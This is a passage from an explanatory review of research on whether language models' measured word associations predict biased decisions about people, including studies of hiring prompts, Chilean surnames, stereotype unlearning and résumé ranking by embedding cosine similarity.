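Putting both tasks in one prompt probably also raises the correlation between word pairings and decisions. When GPT-4 chooses a workshop leader, the text it is continuing already includes its own answer pairing *wedding* with *Julia*. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers would show a correlation even if the two tasks had nothing else in common. Running the tasks in separate conversations would have removed this problem, but Bai and colleagues combined them so that each decision would have a matching association score.

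The tasks also cover the same subject matter, as WEAT and WinoBias did in Katô and Miyao's successful experiment. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic. They also see it as a lesson for designing bias tests, since a test that resembles the decision predicts it better.

### Colours, reasoning and the word test

The word test may not always measure associations with people. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later stage of training that discourages harmful answers. They asked the model to pair *black* and *white* with negative words, guilt and weapons. The share of answers that linked *black* with the negative side rose from 64.1% before alignment to 91.4% after. When they asked openly whether the model agreed with such links, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%.

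When Sun and colleagues replaced *black* and *white* with names such as *DeShawn* and *Jake*, the aligned model gave the biased answer only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, it did so 93.6% of the time, almost the same as in the original test. Sun and colleagues also examined the internal representations of the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that the aligned version represented *black* and *white* in the word test mainly as colours. Their explanation is that the model's safeguards do not activate unless it represents the words as referring to race. When they inserted a representation of race into the smaller model, its biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

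An association between the colour black and *tragic* is old and common in English, and it need not affect how a model judges a job applicant called DeShawn. A high score on the version of the test that uses the words "black" and "white" is therefore weak evidence of bias in hiring decisions. Bai and colleagues' hiring scenario used names, so the bias there cannot come from colour words.

The score also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers, as many current models do by default. Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test for fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

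| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For GPT, Apsel and Jones had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. For Claude, they only changed the reasoning setting in Claude Opus 4.1, so one model has two quite different scores. They did not test decisions, so it is unclear whether reasoning would reduce bias there too. An instruction can also change a model's score. In the preprint by Bai and colleagues, telling GPT-4 to treat everyone equally lowered its average score from 0.40 to 0.24. A score obtained under one setting may not apply to a product that uses another.

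### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether newer models' associations predict their decisions, using social class in Chile. Surnames in Santiago cluster by wealth and neighbourhood, so a model can learn which ones suggest a privileged background. The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten that are rare but have no particular link to class. The rare names were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be rare.

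To measure association, Abdullah X had each model distribute 100 points over the kinds of university and school that a person with a given surname might have attended. The score is the average number of points given to the high-status options. To measure decisions, the models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's file contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each, 8,256 in total.

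The table compares elite with common surnames. A positive number means that the elite surnames got more.

| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision (standard deviations) | Decision effect equivalent to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | -0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | -0.049 | No |
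| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | -0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | -0.034 | No |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. It was significant in all eight models when the comparison was with the rare surnames, so the rarity of the names alone does not explain it.

The last column reports an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, set in advance. An ordinary test may find no significant difference only because it had too little data. Five models passed the equivalence test. The two GPT models did not, because their estimates were too imprecise, and Llama's estimate was close to the margin.

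In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores, a cutoff that selects 20% of one group would select 17.3% of a group whose average is 0.10 standard deviations lower, a ratio of 0.87. With a cutoff that selects 5% of the first group, the ratio would be 0.81. Even the largest gap the test allows would satisfy the four-fifths rule in both cases, though only narrowly in the second. The estimated gaps for the five models that passed are much smaller.

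Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.63). This is weak evidence because the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.59 to 0.79. The correlation also uses raw points, although Llama and DeepSeek scored applicants on a very different scale from the other models. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is about -0.19. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, it was 0.07, also not significant.

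The decision effects are so close to zero that the associations had almost nothing to predict, so the individual models are more informative than the correlation. When Abdullah X gave the models the option not to guess, Gemini still inferred a social background from every elite surname and from none of the others, but it gave applicants with elite and common surnames the same scores. Llama had one of the weakest associations but the largest decision effect.

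Abdullah X planned to repeat the prompts and vary the language but did not run these checks because the project exceeded its budget. The results apply to one set of prompts about invented applicants.

### Choosing between people and scoring them

Bai and colleagues found widespread bias in decisions, while Abdullah X found almost none. One likely reason is the form of the decision, since a forced choice can magnify a tiny preference. Suppose a model would rate Ben at 70.1 and Julia at 70.0 as leader of the management workshop. The gap is negligible if the model scores them separately, but if it has to choose between them, it can pick Ben every time.

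Bai and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time. The table shows its approval rate, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Person | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| From the marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| From the other group | 0.93 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 no longer kept marginalised people out of the favourable roles. For example, it approved women for science classes 91% of the time. It was still more likely to approve marginalised people for the unfavourable roles. In this experiment, changing the question removed much of the bias without any change to the model.

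The evidence given to the model also matters. In the decision test, GPT-4 wrote the profiles itself. In one of the preprint's examples, the prompt gave it only the names Julia and Daniel and the fact that they were married. GPT-4 recommended Daniel for the workshop on professional life because of his experience in a corporate environment, and Julia for the one on home because of her interest in home management. The stereotype could enter while the model was inventing the profiles, and the recommendation then followed from them. This is less likely when a hospital supplies real résumés. In the Chilean study, the evidence was identical for every surname.

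But forced choice does not always produce stereotypical decisions. In the hiring test by Guey and colleagues, where both candidates wanted the same job, most models favoured the woman. In Bai's workshop example, by contrast, one option is stereotypically female and the other stereotypically male, so an association between names and topics can directly determine the answer.

A strict scoring scheme is also not the only reason for the small effects in Chile. Abdullah X includes a version without explicit weights for the four kinds of evidence. In that version, only Mistral showed a nominally significant difference, about one point in favour of elite surnames, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two studies also used different models and different social groups. Neither gave the same models the same fixed evidence in both forms, which would show how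 much the form matters.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog about Bai's preprint, Jessica argues that such biases should not surprise anyone. Developers cannot remove unwanted associations from every possible prompt, so a researcher can always find prompts that reveal them. Jessica suggests asking how often a task, such as ranking résumés, occurs in real use. By that standard, the Chilean scoring task is closer to practice than the drawing competition. But recruiters also choose between almost equally good applicants, and the forced choice is realistic in those cases.

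### Bias before and after prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reached a more worrying conclusion than most of the research on fine-tuning. They tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias sentences. Before prompting, they measured which of two occupations a model gave the higher probability as a continuation. After prompting, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to. In both cases, an occupation's score was the difference between how often the model chose it in sentences with *he* and in sentences with *she*.

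Scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the number and content of the worked examples in the prompt were changed. In a question-answering test, the correlations were also very high for age and socioeconomic status, but were as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the size of the bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt. The study used the same sentences and score on both sides of the comparison, so its finding that a model's answers stay consistent when the form of the question changes does not establish that a WEAT score predicts decisions.

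Prompts designed to remove the bias worked unevenly. In the most effective existing method, the model reasoned with neutral placeholders before restoring the original words. This cut the average bias in Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the underlying models, although they do not claim that the original bias causes the later one.

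### Unlearning stereotypes before a decision

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the underlying models. They measured associations with questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, comparing the probabilities of *women* and *men* as answers. They then trained three small models to make the two answers about equally likely, with a penalty for changing the models' responses to neutral prompts.

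The gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma 2 and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi-3. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and altered models on three datasets about employment, income and credit. They converted each person's record into a short text that included their sex, and measured how accuracy, selection rates and error rates differed between women and men.

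The gap was smaller with the altered model in 23 of 27 comparisons. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the model and then observed the decisions. But the effect was usually small. The table gives the selection-rate gaps for Llama 3.1.

| Dataset | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Income | 0.308 | 0.303 |
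| Credit | 0.050 | 0.118 |

Removing about nine-tenths of the measured association reduced the gap for income by less than 2%. For credit, the smallest dataset, the gap more than doubled, although for Phi-3 it fell from 0.138 to 0.070. The income records contain a large difference between women and men, and a model can learn this difference regardless of what it previously associated with *women*. This agrees with what Steed and colleagues found for RoBERTa. Arzaghi and colleagues obtained some larger reductions when they also added copies of the records with the sex changed.

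The retraining updated all the model's weights, so it may also have changed more than the association, and those other changes could explain some of the improvement.

### Associations that leave hiring rates unchanged

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside models for associations that do not show up in the models' decisions. They averaged a model's internal vectors for sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and for sentences by novices, then subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get a direction that represents expertise. They scored a person's expertise by how far the model's vector for the prompt lies along this direction.

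To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added it to or subtracted it from the vectors while three models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job. The table shows the percentage of applicants each model would hire.

| Model | Direction subtracted | Unaltered | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
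| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The names on the résumés indicated gender and race. Fuentes and Mueller report that the internal scores differed between groups but the hiring rates did not. They conclude that behavioural tests often underestimate the associations a model encodes, and that those associations could appear in its behaviour after further fine-tuning or under unusual prompts.

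The first part of the conclusion is plausible, especially for yes-or-no decisions. Llama would hire 95% of all applicants, which leaves little room for a difference between groups. A difference might appear if an employer used the same model but accepted fewer applicants.

The evidence on gender and race is less clear than the conclusion suggests. In a second experiment, the models answered professional questions from users who mentioned their gender, race or income. The text describes differences in the expertise score by race and gender, but the caption of the main chart reports no significant differences for either. Contrary to the stereotype, the larger Gemma model gave high expertise scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users. In Llama, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so it is very unlikely that the direction normally determined its answers.

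Adding a large vector to a model shows that the direction can change a decision, but not that the much smaller natural differences between groups do so. The hiring rates suggest that these differences did not change decisions in this task. A developer could reasonably treat such a difference as a reason to test the model on other tasks, but not as proof of discrimination in this one.

### The same dispute about people

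Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the human IAT predicts behaviour. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Oswald and colleagues concluded that it predicts discrimination poorly, and no better than questionnaires that ask about attitudes directly. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied that even a weak relation can have large effects on society when it holds across many decisions. Their argument could also apply to software, but only if the associations measured in it are at least weakly related to its decisions.

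Forscher and colleagues (2019) reviewed experiments that tried to change people's implicit associations. Scores often changed a little, but the changes did not lead to corresponding changes in behaviour. Similarly, in experiments on language models, lowering a model's association score has usually changed its decisions much less than the score.

Another meta-analysis from 2019, by Kurdi and colleagues, found that the relation between the test and behaviour varied widely between studies. Bai and colleagues quote its advice that researchers should ask under what conditions the two agree, rather than whether they agree at all. They took the idea of directly comparing two people from this research, because such comparisons seem to reveal implicit bias in people more readily than separate judgements do.

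They warn against comparing human and model scores, because the human test measures reaction times and the prompted test records explicit answers. Apsel and Jones describe a newer view of the IAT that narrows this difference somewhat. On this view, a person's score reflects which ideas often occur together in their surroundings more than private prejudice. Word vectors also record what occurs together, which would explain why they reproduce IAT results so well without showing how anyone will act.

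Psychologists use indirect tests partly because they can rarely watch the same person decide the same case twice with only the name changed. Researchers can easily make this comparison with a language model, and the 8,256 answers in the Chilean study cost only about three dollars.

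## Systems that decide by cosine similarity

A model's vectors usually affect decisions about people only through a trained classifier or a prompted model. Some recruitment software instead ranks applicants directly by the cosine between their résumé and the job description, then passes the top of the list to a recruiter. A small difference in cosine can therefore determine whether anyone reads an application.

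### From job description to shortlist

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its version of this pipeline on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring. The ranking stage has four steps.

1. A text-embedding model turns the job description into a vector.
2. The same model turns each résumé into a vector.
3. The program computes the cosine between each résumé and the job description.
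4. It sorts the résumés by cosine and passes on a fixed number, such as the top ten.

Many commercial products first extract education, work history and skills into a structured profile, according to Shkajoti's master's thesis, *Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* (2026). If a product discards the name before step 2, changing the name cannot affect the cosine. Shkajoti also notes that vendors rarely disclose their exact models. Most audits therefore describe pipelines that researchers built themselves from available models.

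### A difference of 0.01

Suppose the hospital receives 100 applications for an engineering job and a recruiter reads the ten that rank highest. One résumé has a cosine similarity to the job description of 0.742 when the name at the top is *John* and 0.732 when only the name is changed to *Anna*. The change widens the angle between the résumé and the job description by less than one degree. The table shows the effect in two invented pools of applicants.

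| | Crowded pool | Spread-out pool |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant in 8th place | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| The résumé with *John* | 0.742 (9th) | 0.742 (9th) |
| The next five applicants | 0.740, 0.738, 0.736, 0.735, 0.733 | 0.725, 0.710, 0.690, 0.675, 0.660 |
| The résumé with *Anna* | 0.732 (14th) | 0.732 (9th) |

With the new name, the applicant drops five places in the crowded pool and loses the chance of an interview, but loses nothing in the other pool.

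The same is true of whole groups. Suppose women's cosines are 0.01 lower than men's on average, and both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |

A gap of 0.01 fails the four-fifths rule at both cut-offs when the applicants' scores are close together, but passes at both when the scores are more spread out. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to tell whether the ranking treats women much worse than men.

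### Wilson and Caliskan's test of résumé ranking

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three large text-embedding models built on Mistral 7B: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They used 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They made 80 versions of each résumé, all with the surname Williams but each with a different first name, using 20 names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

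Before adding names, the researchers checked that the cosines carried some information about suitability. Résumés from the same occupation as the job scored 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations, so a shift of 0.01 is nearly a quarter of that difference. The check shows that the scores can distinguish between occupations, but not that they can identify the better candidates within an occupation.

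For each job description, the researchers selected the top 10% of résumés and tested whether the groups appeared equally often. With nine occupations and three models, they ran 27 tests for each comparison.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
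| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

(The first row contains an error, because no whole number out of 27 gives 8.6% or 6.3%.) Black men did worst, which neither the race comparison nor the gender comparison would have shown alone.

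These percentages don't measure how much a group lost, only how many tests found a difference. The same names also recur on every résumé, so the selected documents are not independent, and a chi-square test can make a difference look more certain than it is. Seshadri and colleagues ran similar tests on four commercial models. When they pooled the results for all jobs in an occupation, the share of significant tests rose from 3.66% to 30.68%, although the rankings had not changed.

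Only GritLM favoured female names in any occupation. These occupations included engineering, where women hold 15.4% of the jobs and where an association between *engineer* and men would have predicted a preference for male names. Wilson and Caliskan found that the models' preferences did not match the makeup of each occupation, and suggest that the models treat White and male names as a default.

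Shortening the résumés to a name and a job title raised the share of tests with a significant gender difference from 63.0% to 85.2%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured women, which rose from 11.1% to 33.3% of all tests. Black names were also favoured more often, in 33.3% of tests. A name has more influence in a short document, but shortening the résumés did not simply strengthen the preferences found with full ones.

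The frequency of the names mattered even more. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black male names, to reflect the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as common as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This control is rough because the counts for *May*, *Hope* and *Grant* include the ordinary words. Still, the main result may be due more to how often a name appeared in the models' training data than to the models' associations with Black people. This explanation would not help a Black applicant with a rare name, and disparate impact does not depend on the cause. But an auditor can reverse the result by choosing different names.

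### Unstable rankings and disadvantaged groups

Seshadri and colleagues measured what share of the top résumés fell off the shortlist when they changed the name to one typical of another race or gender. With a shortlist of five, 45.75% fell off on average. Even with a shortlist of 100, more than 12% did for every model.

Much of this had nothing to do with race or gender, since swapping a name for another from the same group did about as much damage. In Mistral's embedding model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 72.76% of the top five. An applicant could reasonably complain about losing an interview because of line breaks, but this would not be sex discrimination.

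The study also supports the point about crowded pools. Gender swaps removed 31.78% of the shortlisted résumés in a set that a language model had written, mostly for technology jobs, and 25.47% in a more varied public set. Seshadri and colleagues think the first figure is probably higher because the technology résumés overlapped more in content.

Some of the effects favoured one group. In Mistral's model, 63.28% of the top five dropped out when male names became female, compared with 27.93% for the reverse change. White men were the most frequently selected group in 72.73% of that model's rankings. In Cohere's model, White women were the most frequently selected group, in 48.05% of rankings, so a buyer cannot assume that every embedding model favours men.

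ColBERT, a different kind of search engine, compares each word of a query with its best match in a document and adds up the results. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) found that swapping one person's name for another changed a profile's score by an average of 11.4%, while replacing the name with an invented string changed it by 13.7%. A score change after a name swap is therefore not enough to show that the engine responds to race or gender.

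Small average shifts in cosine similarity can also hide large changes in rank. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, created 100 artificial candidates for each of five jobs. They made nine versions of each candidate with different combinations of gender, age, residence, language and disability. Average cosines rose by 0.0013 to 0.0074, but candidates moved by four to five places out of 100, and 8% to 16% of each top ten dropped out. Shkajoti's audit of Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model, used artificial CVs that differed in gender and nationality. It also found that differences that looked small in the scores became clearer in the rankings.

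The ManpowerGroup audit recorded no failures on its nine measures, but this is weak evidence of fairness. The audit ranked each version of the candidates only against others of the same version. If a system took 0.01 from every woman's cosine, the order among the women would stay the same, so the audit's form of the four-fifths ratio would be 1. A separate check on average cosines tolerates shifts of up to 0.02, but in the table of selection rates, a shift of 0.01 nearly halved women's chances of selection.

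### Gender in nine embedding models

Other recruitment systems feed the résumé's vector to a trained scorer instead of comparing it with a job description. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine embedding models on 24,000 artificial applicant profiles in their 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They first trained a network to guess each applicant's gender. Depending on the embedding model, it was right 96.9% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies, and still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time after names, pronouns and titles were removed.

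They then trained networks to predict suitability scores that were deliberately biased by gender. The dataset also includes unbiased scores, so they could count how many of the 100 best applicants each network placed in its own top 100. The table shows results for three of the nine models, with the original biographies before the arrow and the edited ones after it.

| Embedding model | Gender guessed correctly | Best men found | Best women found |
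|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 97.6% → 75.7% | 98.0% → 81.6% | 35.3% → 60.8% |
| BERT | 99.0% → 77.4% | 91.8% → 81.6% | 39.2% → 66.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% → 80.2% | 95.9% → 85.7% | 47.0% → 70.6% |

Removing the explicit gender words made gender harder to guess and narrowed the gap between men and women in every model. But the models that revealed gender most clearly did not have the largest gaps. Across the nine models, the correlation between gender leakage and the size of the gap, calculated from the published figures, was -0.35 with the original biographies and -0.38 with the edited ones, neither significantly different from zero. Gender leakage therefore did not help identify the fairest model, although the researchers tuned each network separately, which may have obscured a relation.

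A program that ranks by cosine similarity does not learn from biased scores, so these results do not show that it would have the same gaps.

### Why these cosines are better evidence than WEAT

WEAT uses word lists, but when a program ranks applicants by cosine, an auditor can compute the cosines from the same résumés and job descriptions the program uses. The auditor doesn't have to assume anything about how the program uses the vectors, because it only sorts by cosine. With the cut-off and the other applicants' scores, the auditor can work out exactly who would lose a place if the name on a résumé changed.

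This advantage disappears if the test differs from the real system. The ManpowerGroup pipeline, for example, uses a language model to extract role, skills and education from each résumé and embeds only the extract. An auditor who embedded whole résumés would be testing a different system, even with the same embedding model.

### Before and after the ranking

Even a test that reproduces the ranking exactly does not account for who applied. Wilson and Caliskan gave every group the same number of résumés, whereas a real engineering job might attract 90 men and 10 women. A program that selected 10% of each would shortlist nine men and one woman, and the ratio of the two selection rates would be 1. If women did not apply because of the wording of the advertisement, the cosines between résumés and the job description would not show it.

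Real résumés from women and men also differ in more than names. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often wrote *cared* or *volunteered*, while men more often wrote *repaired* or *competed*. When Seshadri and colleagues added awards, clubs and volunteering to match each name, more résumés dropped out than when they used names alone.

Errors can also enter before the ranking. InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform, uses a version of BERT to assign standard job titles to applicants' past jobs, and these titles feed its matching of applicants to vacancies. *Analyzing bias and discrimination in an algorithmic hiring use case* (Quer, Via and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on real applicants' data and found no gender discrimination. Its main measure was how often the system accepted a correct title, which was over 99.9% for both women and men. According to the paper's counts,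 the system picked the wrong title for 1.9% of women's past jobs and 0.7% of men's. The difference is small, but a later cosine comparison would use the wrong titles as if they were correct.

Later filters can reduce, increase or reverse a disparity. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), only GPT-3.5-turbo, out of thirteen prompted models, significantly favoured men when screening résumés. Claude 3 Haiku approved women 5.8 percentage points more often than men. A company that used a model like Claude 3 Haiku after a cosine ranking could interview a balanced set of candidates even if the ranking favoured men.

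Neither a later model nor a recruiter can correct a mistake about an applicant who never reaches them. A recruiter who reads only the top ten can reject an applicant the program ranked too high, but will not notice one it wrongly placed 14th. Human review protects the second applicant only if the recruiter reads further down the list or treats the ranking as a suggested reading order.
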